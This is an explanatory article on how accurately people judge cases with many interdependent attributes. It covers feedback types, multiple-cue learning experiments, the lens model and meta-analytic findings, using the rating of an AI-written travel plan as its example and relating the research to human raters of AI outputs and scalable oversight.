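# How accurately people judge things with many interdependent attributes, and what outcome feedback changes

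## Judgements with many attributes, and the kinds of feedback a rater can get

A multi-attribute judgement is a single verdict based on several pieces of information, such as a teacher's mark for an essay or a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk from age, symptoms and test results. Psychologists have run experiments on such judgements since the 1950s. Typically, a person repeatedly predicts a hidden value from a few clues, and the experimenter compares the predictions with the truth. Researchers have studied, among other things, how accurate people are when there are many clues that depend on one another, and whether people improve when they learn the right answer after each attempt. Both questions now matter in practice to AI developers, who train their systems partly on people's judgements of which outputs are good.

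### A travel plan and its rater

Suppose a client asks an AI system to plan a short trip to Lisbon. The client can spend at most £900, can travel only between 3 and 9 May, does not drive, and would like a quiet hotel near the old town. The system writes a plan with flights, a hotel and transport between the airport and the hotel. Someone at a travel agency then judges whether the plan meets the client's budget, dates, transport needs and preferences.

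That person is the rater, someone who judges the quality, correctness or value of something. Each piece of information about the plan, such as the fare or the arrival time, is an attribute, which psychologists usually call a "cue". The criterion is the true answer that the rater is trying to match. Here it is whether the plan meets the brief, which a colleague with enough time could establish by checking every booking and timetable. If the rater gives a score out of 100 instead of a yes or a no, the criterion is the score that the plan deserves.

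Accuracy is the agreement between the rater's judgements and the criterion over many cases. We can learn very little about accuracy from a single plan, because a rater who says yes to everything will be right about every good plan. The simplest measure for yes-or-no verdicts is the share that are right. For scores, researchers generally use a correlation, which a statistical description called the lens model splits into parts.

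### Number, redundancy and interaction

People may mean different things when they call a judgement like this one "complex". They may only mean that there are many attributes to check. A travel plan that lists a fare and two dates has few attributes, and one that also lists a luggage allowance, cancellation terms and breakfast has more. Each addition means more work, but the rater can check the luggage allowance without considering breakfast.

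Attributes are redundant when they are correlated, so that knowing one helps a rater guess another. For example, expensive hotels tend to have more stars and larger rooms, so a rater who already knows the price learns less from the stars and room size than if the three were unrelated. Redundancy depends on the set of cases. If a festival pushed every hotel in the city up to the same price, a rater could no longer use price to guess the stars, even though the client's preferences had not changed.

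An interaction is a case where the effect of one attribute on the criterion depends on the value of another. In the travel plan, a later flight changes which hotel is acceptable. Suppose the last train into town leaves before midnight and a taxi would break the budget, and suppose the plans deserve these scores:

| | Hotel in the old town | Hotel beside the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Flight lands at 15:00 | 90 | 60 |
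| Flight lands at 00:30 | 20 | 70 |

Moving to the airport hotel lowers the score by 30 points with the afternoon flight but raises it by 50 with the late flight. A rater therefore needs to know the arrival time to judge what the airport hotel is worth.

A little algebra makes the difference from redundancy exact. Let *x*₁ be 1 for the late flight and 0 for the early one, and let *x*₂ be 1 for the airport hotel and 0 for the one in town. The table is then the equation

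*Y* = 90 − 70*x*₁ − 30*x*₂ + 80*x*₁*x*₂

and the last term, the product, is the interaction. Without it the hotel would carry a fixed weight of −30 whatever the flight. Redundancy is the correlation between *x*₁ and *x*₂ across the plans that reach the rater, and it appears nowhere in the equation. So either can occur without the other. They can also occur together: if the AI system nearly always pairs late flights with airport hotels, the two attributes correlate as well as interact, and the rater will rarely see the combination that earns 20. "Interdependent attributes" covers both kinds of link, which is why it matters to say which one is meant.

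A curved relationship involves only one attribute, so it is not a form of interdependence. For example, a connection between two flights can be too short or too long, so its value rises and then falls as it gets longer.

In research on learning, Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) draw a related distinction in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*. They call memorising the symbols of the periodic table difficult but not complex, since there are many symbols but a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. They contrast this with solving 3*x* = 9, where the equation and its solution contain 15 symbols that a beginner has to consider together to understand the solution. Their notion of interacting elements is wider than the statistical one because it includes anything a person must hold in mind at the same time, whether or not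 a product term describes it.

### Wood's definition of task complexity

One of the most cited attempts to quantify this is Robert Wood's 1986 paper *Task complexity*. In Wood's definition, every task has a product, acts that lead to it, and information cues on which the person bases those acts. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, illustrate the definition with an example from criminal justice, where the product is a decision on whether a defendant will reoffend. Wood derives three types of complexity from the acts and cues.

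Component complexity depends on how many distinct acts the task requires and how many distinct cues the person must process in performing them. Coordinative complexity concerns the relationships among these inputs and between them and the product, for instance that one act has to wait for the result of another. Dynamic complexity arises when those relationships change during the work. Nadolski, Kirschner and colleagues (2005), in *Development of an instrument for measuring the complexity of learning tasks*, give the example of a pilot who is landing a plane and must respond to changing weather and height. Total complexity is a weighted sum:

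TC = α·TC₁ + β·TC₂ + γ·TC₃

where TC₁, TC₂ and TC₃ are the component, coordinative and dynamic parts.

In a study of factory managers, *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) calculated these terms for each task. For TC₁, they counted the non-redundant cues each act needs and added up the counts. For TC₂, they counted the links from one act to another that relies on it. They froze the data during each task, so TC₃ was zero, and set α to 1 and β to 2, weights they credit to Wood. Finding the day in May when a factory consumed the most takes three cues, one act and no dependencies, for a total of 3. Their hardest task, choosing three machines for three repair crews with no two machines from the same family, had a TC₁ of 19 and a TC₂ of 6, for a total of 19 + 2 × 6 = 31.

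The travel plan yields to the same treatment. Say the rater performs four checks and then gives a verdict:

- cost, from the fare, the hotel price and the budget (3 cues)
- dates, from the plan's dates and the client's (2 cues)
- flight, from the arrival time and the last train (2 cues)
- hotel, from its location, its noise and the client's preferences (3 cues)

The verdict needs no new cue, so TC₁ is 10. It depends on all four checks, so TC₂ is 4 and the total is 10 + 2 × 4 = 18. If the late flight matters to the choice of hotel, the rater can no longer finish the hotel check before the flight check. This adds one dependency but no cues, and raises the total to 20.

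The number of attributes is part of component complexity, and interaction between attributes is part of coordinative complexity. Redundancy reduces component complexity, because a cue that merely repeats another is not counted. This is rather crude, since most redundancy is partial, and a count has to treat a hotel's star rating as either new information or none. None of the three features is dynamic. The plan would have dynamic complexity if fares or the airline's timetable changed while the rater was still reading.

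Later authors do not all count complexity the same way, so their scores are not interchangeable. Salimzadeh and colleagues equate coordinative complexity with the number of steps, and treat every case a participant works through as a step. A score of 30 on their scale may therefore mean thirty easy cases with no links between them. They count relationships between attributes under component complexity, where *n* attributes and all their combinations make 2ⁿ − 1 cues, or 3 for two attributes and 255 for eight. They also keep the three parts of complexity separate because they consider it unclear how the parts relate, which is hard to reconcile with the ready-made weights of 1 and 2.

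A broader complaint is that all such counts ignore the person. Chen and colleagues consider this a flaw, because material that overwhelms a beginner may be a single familiar item to an expert. For example, an agent who has booked Lisbon a hundred times sees "lands at 00:30" and immediately thinks of the airport hotel. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, reserve "complexity" for the task and its setting and "difficulty" for what the person experiences. This distinction is helpful here because it leaves open how much a given increase in complexity harms accuracy.

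### What a rater can learn after a judgement

The agency may want its rater to improve, and it has several quite different things it could tell them.

With outcome feedback, a rater makes a judgement and then learns the correct answer, or whether they were right. The agency might say, "You approved this plan, but it did not meet the client's brief." The rater then has to work out what was wrong.

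Task information describes how the attributes actually relate to the criterion. For example, a rater might be told, "In these plans the arrival time matters about twice as much as the hotel's price, and after midnight only an airport hotel will do." The first half gives weights and the second half gives an interaction.

Cognitive feedback describes how the rater has been using the attributes: "Over your last fifty plans you went mostly by the hotel's price and hardly used the arrival time." The rater is not told whether this was wise.

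Many authors use "cognitive feedback" more broadly. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) includes the characteristics of the task as well as those of the person's thinking, so a study under that label may have given people the true weights, their own weights, or both. An experiment by Newton (1965) shows how to separate them. Participants predicted school grade averages from four cues. One condition had no outcome feedback. In five others, participants received an overall index of their accuracy and varying amounts of further information: the correlations between the cues and the actual grades (task information), the correlations between the cues and their own predictions (cognitive feedback in the narrow sense), or both.

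The agency would need the correct answer to a case to give outcome feedback on it. For task information, it would need an analysis of how the attributes relate to correct answers over many cases, or an expert who already knows how they relate. It could give cognitive feedback without correct answers, using only a record of the rater's judgements and the attributes they saw, so it could offer this feedback even for plans that nobody can check. Outcome feedback can follow every judgement, but a description of how someone weighs attributes makes sense only after a batch of judgements.

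### A multiple-cue experiment from the first trial to the last

Most of what psychologists know about these kinds of feedback comes from one type of experiment. Little and Lewandowsky (2012), in *Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, describe it as a way of studying how well people learn imperfect relationships between cues and outcomes. According to Holzworth, Smedslund ran the first such study in 1955, and Kenneth Hammond and his students in the United States and Mats Björkman and Berndt Brehmer in Sweden later built research programmes around the method.

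In a version that Todd and Hammond published in 1965, 72 undergraduates at the University of Colorado looked at cards. Each card showed a circle with a chord inside it and a pointer on its edge. The students had to use three cues, the size of the circle and the positions of the chord and the pointer, to estimate a number on the back of the card, called the criterion.

On the first card, a student can only guess, say, 12. In a group with outcome feedback, the student then learns that the number is 17. The next card has a larger circle and a higher number. Size may be the reason, but the chord and the pointer have also moved, and the student can't tell from one card which change was responsible. The student adjusts and guesses again, repeating this for the rest of the session.

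Todd and Hammond compared three groups of students. One received outcome feedback, another received what the researchers called lens model feedback, and the third received both. Lens model feedback let students compare their reliance on each cue with the cue's true relationship to the number. In the terms used above, it combines cognitive feedback with task information.

Other experimenters kept the procedure but changed how the cues on the cards related to the right answer. In 1965 Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials each, with three cues whose best weights were .50, .33 and .17. The right answers depended partly on chance, so even someone who used exactly those weights would have made predictions that correlated with them at about .83. In most of Uhl's 1963 tasks, which ran for 150 trials, a weighted combination of three cues gave the exact answer. Hammond and Summers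 built a task in which one cue had a straight-line relation to the answer and another had a curved one. Cues can also be yes-or-no facts, such as whether a colour is red or green, instead of lengths or positions.

One variation has what Wood calls dynamic complexity, meaning that the relationship between the cues and the outcome changes during the task. Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 29 nurses three cues with weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. After a hundred trials, they reversed the order of the weights without changing anything the nurses could see on a single trial.

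By the last trial, the experimenter has a list of cue values, estimates and correct answers for each participant. The experimenter can divide this list into blocks of, say, twenty trials to see how the participant's weights change over the session and whether the estimates become more accurate.

These tasks only partly resemble rating travel plans. Researchers deliberately use circles and pointers, which have no particular meaning, so that participants bring few prior beliefs to the task, whereas a rater at a travel agency has many. And when the criterion is a weighted sum, as it was for Peterson and colleagues and for Uhl, the attributes don't interact, so the task cannot show whether people would learn about interactions like the one in the midnight flight example.

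### Raters of AI outputs and scalable oversight

Someone who judges an AI system's outputs is in much the same position as the participant with the cards, but the stakes are higher because the judgements feed back into the system's training. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out the situation. An AI model produces text, code or actions. The criterion is the real quality of each output, which someone could in principle establish even if it is not apparent at the time. Human raters say which outputs they prefer, and developers use those preferences to adjust the model, so any systematic error by the raters can end up in the model's behaviour. The institute names limited attention, prior beliefs and flawed reasoning among the likely sources of such error.

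Outputs of this sort have many attributes, which often interact. A line of code may be correct or cause a serious failure depending on another line far above it, and a rater who only reads the code may be unable to tell whether it will run. The travel plan is a mild case. The rater can see the fare and the dates, but not the time of the last train unless the AI system included it, and that time may be wrong.

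Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. UK AISI describes the idea as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can be trusted to make. A second AI system might assist the rater, or two strong models might generate opposing arguments about an answer while the rater decides between them. For the Lisbon trip, an assistant could point out that the flight lands after the last train has gone, and the rater would then have only one timetable to check.

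## Measuring accuracy with the lens model

An assistant that points out the last train may or may not make the rater more accurate. The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, but it is hard to interpret without the chance level, which depends on the mix of cases. Suppose 80 of 100 plans meet the brief and a rater approves 80 plans without reading any. The rater will approve about 64 of the good plans and reject about 4 of the bad ones, so about 68 verdicts will be right. If only 50 of the 100 plans meet the brief, a rater who approves 80 unread will be right about 50 times. A score of 70% is therefore barely above chance in the first batch but well above it in the second.

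If a rater ignores the plans, the correlation between the rater's scores and the deserved scores will be close to zero, whatever mix of plans the batch contains. Researchers call this correlation "achievement". Achievement alone doesn't explain why a rater does badly, but the lens model separates the possible reasons. Someone with an achievement of 0.5 may be giving the attributes the wrong weights, applying good weights erratically, or doing about as well as the available information allows.

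### Two regressions and an equation

The lens model goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who held that people cannot observe most of what they want to know and have to infer it from cues, as if through a lens. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (*Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, 2026) give the example of a tourist in Manhattan who guesses the heights of skyscrapers from the number of floors and the buildings nearby. In 1964 Kenneth Hammond and others put the idea in statistical form, and Ledyard Tucker published the equation that researchers still use.

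To apply it, the travel agency would need perhaps a hundred plans. For each one it records the attributes as numbers, such as the fare, the arrival time and the hotel's distance from the old town. It also records the score the plan deserves, *Y*ₑ, and the score the rater gave it, *Y*ₛ. As Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the method, the researcher then fits two linear regressions to the same attributes:

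*Y*ₑ = *b*ₑ₁*x*₁ + *b*ₑ₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₑₖ*x*ₖ + error

*Y*ₛ = *b*ₛ₁*x*₁ + *b*ₛ₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₛₖ*x*ₖ + error

The first regression finds the weights that best predict the deserved scores, and the second finds the weights that best predict the rater's scores. Each also leaves an error for every plan, the part of the score that the weighted sum fails to predict. Four correlations summarise the results:

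- Predictability of the task, Re, is the correlation between the deserved scores and the first regression's predictions of them.
- Consistency, Rs, is the correlation between the rater's scores and the second regression's predictions of them.
- Matching, G, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of errors.

The lens model equation combines them:

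achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the lens model equation a mathematical identity, which means that it holds for any set of scores and is not a theory of how people think. Least-squares regression leaves errors uncorrelated with the attributes, and therefore with any weighted sum of them. So the rater's scores and the deserved scores can only vary together through their predicted parts or through their errors. If we scale both sets of scores to a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the errors have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Multiplying each pair of standard deviations by the matching correlation, G for the predicted parts and C for the errors, gives the equation's two terms.

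Re depends on the task and on which attributes the researcher records. In the experiment by Peterson, Hammond and Summers, for example, chance limited Re to about .83. If the agency doesn't record arrival times, Re will probably fall, even though nothing has changed for the rater.

G depends on the relative weights, so a rater who doubles every weight gets the same G. G can also be high when the rater's weights are wrong. Suppose a plan's arrival time deserves twice the weight of its price, but a rater gives price twice the weight of arrival time. If the two attributes are uncorrelated and on the same scale, G is still 0.80. If late flights tend to come with expensive hotels, so that lateness and price correlate at 0.5, G rises to 0.93, because price now carries some of the information in arrival time.

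A rater will have a low Rs if they score the same plan differently on Monday and Friday, or if they consistently apply a rule that is not a weighted sum. Karelaia and Hogarth use the usual name, "response consistency", in their text and "response linearity" in their diagram, and the second name is more exact.

### The same accuracy from different raters

If a task has an Re of 0.79, a rater has an Rs of 0.80, and C is 0, then a G of 0.88 gives an achievement of 0.88 × 0.79 × 0.80, or about 0.56. If G falls to 0.71, achievement falls to about 0.45. The task is as predictable and the rater as consistent as before, so the whole loss comes from the weights. The table adds two raters who have the poorer weights but still reach 0.56.

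| Rater | G | Re | Rs | C | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good weights | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Poorer weights | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Poorer weights, perfectly consistent | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 | – | 0.56 |
| Poorer weights, useful knowledge outside the linear rule | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

C does not apply to the perfectly consistent rater, whose judgments have no residual errors. That rater's row also shows the accuracy the agency would get by replacing the rater who has poorer weights with a formula that uses those same weights. Karelaia and Hogarth found that this substitution improves accuracy on average.

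Neither percent correct nor achievement would distinguish the three raters who reach 0.56, although they need different help. The agency could tell the perfectly consistent rater the true weights, while the rater with good weights mainly needs to apply them more consistently.

When C is 0, the product G·Rs is the share of the attainable accuracy that the rater achieves. Here it is 0.70 with good weights and 0.57 with poorer ones. Because it leaves out Re, it is a fairer way to compare a rater who has an easy task with one whose task is barely predictable.

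### Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis

Because so many experimenters used the same equation, Karelaia and Hogarth could combine five decades of results. They identified some 200 published and unpublished works and kept the 78 from 1954 to 2006 that had full or nearly full lens model statistics. They left out studies that had no criterion or analysed only the pooled judgements of a group. Most of the remaining studies tested more than one task or condition, so the 78 works supplied 259 "task environments". On average, an environment had 19 participants who made 88 judgements each, and the environments together included almost 320,000 judgements.

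The counts and averages given here come from the 2007 working paper. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers.

Karelaia and Hogarth analyzed participants' average achievement, G, Rs and C for each environment, so their results can show how tasks differ but not how much people differ within a task. Where a study had several blocks of learning trials, they used the last block.

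Across all environments, mean achievement was 0.55, with a mean G of 0.81, Rs of 0.80, Re of 0.79 and C of 0.05. (The worked example used the mean G for tasks with two or three attributes, 0.88, and for tasks with more, 0.71.) Putting the overall means into the equation gives 0.53 rather than 0.55, mainly because an average of products differs from a product of averages. The median G was 0.91, so in most environments people's weights were closer to the best ones than the mean G would indicate.

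Karelaia and Hogarth describe this level of achievement as fairly high, but it is probably too high for everyday judgement. Of the environments, 208 were in laboratories, and 186 gave participants a series of trials to learn the task. In the 67 environments without such trials, mean achievement was 0.44, although these tasks were also less predictable. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, included only studies without feedback or a chance to learn. Over 49 tasks, they found a mean achievement of 0.39, or 0.45 after correcting for measurement error in the judgements and the criteria. For a rater who never learns the right answers, about 0.4 is a better guess than 0.55.

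Achievement varied widely across the studies in that later meta-analysis. Four weather forecasters, two of them students, predicted the next day's maximum temperature with an achievement of 0.96. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings had almost zero correlation with how long the patients lived. That result may reflect the choice of criterion as much as the pathologists' skill, since survival also depends on things that slides can't show. Kaufmann and colleagues make a similar point about a physician who judges whether a patient has cancer but is scored on whether a tumour was detected. Cancer can exist without a detectable tumour, so the physician could be right and still get a low score.

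### Where interactions go

The two regressions contain only weighted sums, so they can't represent an interaction like the one between the flight and the hotel. In that example, the afternoon flight scored 90 points with the hotel in town and 60 with the airport hotel, while the late flight scored 20 and 70. If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear rule subtracts 30 points for the late flight and adds 10 for the airport hotel. It therefore predicts 70 and 80 for the afternoon flight, and 40 and 50 for the late one. Each prediction is off by 20 points, and the rule rates the airport hotel higher even for someone who lands at three in the afternoon.

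Re for this task is only 0.62. A rater who gives all four kinds of plan the right score has an achievement of 1 and a G of 1, but an Rs of only 0.62, because the rater's scores are identical to the deserved ones and the linear rule predicts both equally well. The first term of the equation contributes 0.38 to the rater's achievement, and the second, where C is 1, contributes the remaining 0.62. Someone who looked only at Rs would wrongly think this rater inconsistent. A rater who always followed the linear rule would have a G and an Rs of 1, but an achievement of only 0.62.

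A rater can have a high C without understanding any interaction between attributes. The rater may have used a curved relationship between one attribute and the criterion, or may know something the researcher didn't record, such as that the hotel is next to a building site. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean C of 0.13 where participants had to find or estimate the attributes themselves, and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. They put the difference down to information the researchers had left out of their models. The mean was also higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03).

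A researcher who suspects a particular interaction can add the product of the two attributes to both regressions. The interaction then counts towards Re, Rs and G like any other attribute. This is practical for one or two interactions, but eight attributes form 28 possible pairs, and most raters will not judge enough cases to estimate all their weights reliably.

Some evidence suggests that leaving interactions out loses little. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier work by Berndt Brehmer and colleagues in which linear models fitted human judgements well and non-linear parts explained only a small share of the variation. The mean C of 0.05 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data also suggests this. But many of their sources gave no value for C, so Karelaia and Hogarth entered it as 0, which they considered reasonable because of how the experimenters had generated the data. Tasks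 whose right answer is a weighted sum contain no interactions to find, so the low average is weak evidence about how people judge a travel plan or a piece of code.

### Bias and missing criteria

Correlations also don't reflect the general level of the scores. A rater who scores every plan 20 points too high has the same achievement as one who gets the level right, but may approve plans that the agency should reject. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the method implicitly treats errors in either direction as equally bad. For the agency, though, sending a client to Lisbon on an unworkable plan is much worse than asking for a second draft of a good one.

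The method's dependence on a criterion matters more for judging AI outputs. If nobody knows what the plans deserve, the researcher can't fit the first regression, and so can't calculate Re, G, C or achievement. The researcher can still calculate each rater's weights and Rs, and compare one rater's weights with another's. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses the lens model this way to test whether organisations and language models weight the same cues in the same direction and to the same degree. Such a comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy, since two raters who are both too impressed by a confident tone will agree closely and make the same mistakes.

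Researchers sometimes use an expert's judgement in place of the true value. In one of the medical studies in the 2013 meta-analysis, for example, the criterion for the severity of heart failure was a single physician's opinion. Achievement then measures agreement with that physician, and how well it measures accuracy depends on how often the physician is right.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and response times

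Ordinary linear regression suits scores better than yes-or-no verdicts, because for verdicts it can predict impossible probabilities such as 1.2. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compares written and physical simulations in which nurses decided whether patients were at risk. It replaces both linear regressions with logistic ones, which predict the probability of a yes. The errors of a logistic regression can correlate with the other regression's predictions, so the equation needs three C terms instead of one.

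Both versions assign the rater a single set of weights for the whole series of cases. If the rater starts with poor weights and gradually learns better ones, the regression averages the old and new weights, and some of the learning shows up as inconsistency. Fitting each block of cases separately helps, but leaves fewer judgements for each estimate.

Scholten and colleagues developed their "diffusion lens model" to follow such changes from trial to trial, using response times as well as choices. They tested it on existing data from two experiments with 98 and 160 participants. In each of 246 trials, a participant saw one, two or three of four faces, predicted one of two outcomes, such as whether a witness was lying, and then learned whether the prediction was correct. The two outcomes were equally common, so guessing would give 50% correct. The outcomes also depended partly on chance. A participant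 who always chose the likelier one would have been right in 204 trials, or 83%, so 75% correct is a good result in this task.

The model represents a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that stops at one of two thresholds, one for each answer. The average speed of the build-up depends on how informative the visible faces are and how sensitive the participant is to that information. A participant who knows nothing about the faces has a sensitivity of zero and guesses. Sensitivity can change between trials, and the model includes extra time for taking in each face.

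In the fitted model, sensitivity rose during the session in every condition. The thresholds also moved closer together, which the researchers interpret as participants becoming less cautious. Each additional face added about 150 milliseconds. Faster answers can come from better knowledge or less caution, and the model can separate the two because it uses both the choices and their timing.

It is narrower in scope than the lens model equation because it covers choices between two answers, not scores out of 100. It shows that sensitivity increased but does not specify the rule participants used to learn, and it overestimated their accuracy for some combinations of faces. It also requires the true relationship between the faces and the outcomes as an input, so it cannot measure accuracy without a known criterion either.

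## What happens to accuracy as attributes are added

Suppose a rater checks a travel plan one item at a time and gets each check right 95% of the time, however long the list is. If errors on different checks are independent and the verdict is right only when every check is right, the chance of a right verdict after *k* checks is 0.95ᵏ, or about 86% for three checks and 60% for ten. The verdicts become less accurate even though the rater is just as accurate on each check and no attribute depends on any other. To get back to 86% with ten checks, the rater would have to get each one right about 98.5% of the time.

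This calculation applies to a good plan, which the rater approves only by passing every item. The rater is less likely to misjudge a bad plan. If one of its ten items is at fault, say the hotel is over budget, the rater approves the plan only by missing that fault (a 5% chance) and passing the other nine items (63%), which happens about 3% of the time. By contrast, the rater sends back 40% of good plans with ten items. As the checklist grew, accuracy would fall sharply for an agency whose plans were mostly good but change little for one whose plans were mostly bad.

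Mistakes also tend to cluster, because a tired rater makes several on the same plan. Accuracy would fall to 60% if mistakes were unrelated, but stay at 95% if all ten always fell on the same plans. A real rater will probably land somewhere in between.

Scores behave differently, because errors in a sum partly cancel. Suppose the deserved score is the sum of *k* uncorrelated attributes with equal weights and the same spread, and the rater misreads each one by an error about a third as large as that spread. The correlation between the rater's scores and the deserved ones is then 1/√(1 + 0.33²), or 0.95, whether there are three attributes or ten, because the total error and the real differences between plans both grow with the square root of *k*. So if achievement falls as attributes are added, accumulated small errors can't be the whole explanation.

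### Two attributes, three, and more than three

Karelaia and Hogarth sorted the task environments in their meta-analysis by number of attributes, which they used as a rough stand-in for complexity.

| Attributes | Environments | Achievement | Matching (G) | Consistency (Rs) | Predictability (Re) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
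| More than 3 | 97 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Achievement with more than three attributes was significantly lower than with two, but not significantly lower than with three. Matching dropped significantly above three attributes, while consistency was unrelated to the number of attributes. Karelaia and Hogarth treat these tests only as rough guides because the 259 environments were not a random sample.

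Achievement probably declines less steadily than the achievement column shows. Putting each row's means into the lens model equation, including the small values of C, gives 0.58 for two attributes, 0.57 for three and 0.48 for more than three, so nearly all the loss comes after three. People judging many attributes apply their weights as consistently as people judging few, but their weights match the correct weights less closely.

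One possible reason is that people spread their attention too evenly. Suppose a task has uncorrelated attributes on the same scale, and each attribute deserves half the weight of the one before. If a rater weights them all equally, G falls from 0.95 with two attributes to 0.88 with three and 0.70 with six. Karelaia and Hogarth's data give this idea some support. Mean achievement was 0.66 in tasks where the true weights were equal, and 0.51 in tasks where each weight was larger than all the smaller ones put together. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people start with simplified expectations about how a task works, and that equal weights fit those expectations.

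Part of the drop may also be statistical. From a few dozen judgements, a researcher can estimate eight weights less precisely than two, and the added noise lowers G even when the rater judges just as well.

The field studies don't seem to be responsible for the drop. The table does partly compare field studies with laboratory ones, because all 48 field studies in the meta-analysis had more than three attributes, against 50 of the 208 laboratory studies. But among tasks with more than three attributes, field and laboratory studies did not differ reliably in achievement or matching.

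In those larger tasks, achievement did differ depending on where the attributes came from. It averaged 0.46 over 67 environments when the experimenter supplied the attribute values, and 0.62 over 27 environments when participants had to find or estimate the values themselves. Participants in the second group had better matching (0.80 against 0.67) but were less consistent. The two groups were different people doing different tasks, so the cause is uncertain. Perhaps people who look for attributes themselves pick the ones they already know how to use, while people given a table of attributes feel obliged to use all of it.

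### Redundant attributes

Redundancy among attributes should reduce the loss of accuracy. A rater who overlooks a hotel's stars loses little if the price carries much of the same information. Brunswik called this interchangeability of cues "vicarious functioning" and thought it central to how people cope with an uncertain world. The calculation in the earlier example supports him, since a correlation between price and arrival time improved the matching of a rater who had swapped the weights of those two attributes.

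Karelaia and Hogarth found no such benefit. Mean achievement was 0.61 in the 106 environments with uncorrelated attributes, 0.53 in the 78 with some redundancy, and 0.54 in the 25 with high redundancy. Matching was 0.89, 0.78 and 0.76 in the same three groups. Much of this gap is again due to the number of attributes, since 80% of the three-attribute environments had no redundancy, compared with only 15% of those with more than three. When they held the number of attributes, Re and C constant in a regression, redundancy had no detectable effect on achievement or consistency. Matching was still worse with more redundancy, but the strength of that result depends on the estimation method (*p* = 0.009 with one and 0.072 with another).

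The averages may combine two opposite effects. In environments without learning trials, the product G·Rs, which is roughly the share of the attainable accuracy that people reach, was 0.72 with no redundancy, 0.58 with some and 0.46 with a lot. With learning trials, the figures were 0.73, 0.69 and 0.83. People new to a task may be unable to tell which of several correlated attributes predicts the outcome, while people with practice may have learned that they can rely on almost any of them. This is a guess, because each high-redundancy figure is based on only 12 or 13 environments, and the practised and unpractised people did different tasks.

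The lens model is also poor at detecting the benefit, because it fits a single set of weights to each rater. If a rater judges one hotel by its stars and the next by its price, as Brunswik thought people do, the regression will describe neither habit well. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge this and call for methods that account for such switching.

Researchers who manipulate redundancy directly cannot change the correlation between two cues without also changing something else. In 1968 Schenck trained people on two uncorrelated cues, then raised the correlation between the cues to .40 or .80. Consistency and achievement both went up. But to keep the task as predictable as before, Schenck had to make each cue more informative on its own. In the more predictable version of the task, raising the correlation between the cues to .80 meant raising each cue's own correlation with the answer from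 about .64 to .85, so the improvement is not surprising.

Schmitt and Dudycha (1975), in *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*, avoided this problem. They held constant the predictability of the task and each cue's correlation with the answer, and varied only whether the two cues rose together (positive redundancy) or moved in opposite directions (negative redundancy). Eighty psychology students made 150 predictions each and saw the right answer after every one. In half of the conditions a higher cue meant a lower answer, and those students learned little or nothing.

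In the other half, the cues correlated .60 and .20 with the answer. In the more predictable of the two experiments, they correlated with each other at either .89 or −.63. Achievement did not differ between the two kinds of redundancy, but students with positive redundancy were more consistent and had worse matching than those with negative redundancy. The less predictable experiment showed the same pattern.

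The weights explain the matching result. With negative redundancy the best weights were 1.20 and 0.96, so a student who added the cues in roughly equal parts did well. With positive redundancy they were 2.03 and −1.61, so the best rule subtracted the weaker cue, even though that cue on its own rose with the answer. A travel agency could meet the same problem when rating hotels for a client who wants a bargain. The best hotel has more stars than its price would suggest, so the rater has to count price against a hotel, even though the more expensive hotels on the list are slightly better on the whole. The students did not learn to subtract the weaker cue, and their weights stayed closer to each cue's own correlation with the answer than to the best weights.

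In an earlier experiment by Knowles, Hammond, Stewart and Summers (1971), people with negatively correlated cues learned more slowly but reached similar achievement after 50 trials. So redundancy can change how people reach a given accuracy without changing the accuracy much. It does not help raters cope with a long list of attributes, at least until they have had practice.

### Working memory and factory data

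The meta-analysis compares tasks from different studies, which differ in more than their number of attributes. *An investigation of the role of some person and situation variables* (2017) reports a single experiment that varied the number of cues and whether people saw the cues and feedback as graphs or numbers. It also measured each person's working memory capacity, which is how much someone can hold in mind and work on at once. People learned the task better with fewer cues, with graphs and with more working memory capacity.

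If extra cues reduced accuracy by overloading working memory, people with more capacity should have had a larger advantage when there were more cues. The psychologists found no significant sign of this. Greater capacity helped people more with graphs than with numbers, regardless of how many cues there were. Experiments can easily miss such an interaction, so this result doesn't rule out overload, but it fits just as well with people choosing poor weights for the cues. The psychologists also point out that most earlier experiments presented the cues as numbers, so conclusions from those experiments may not hold for raters who see charts or pictures.

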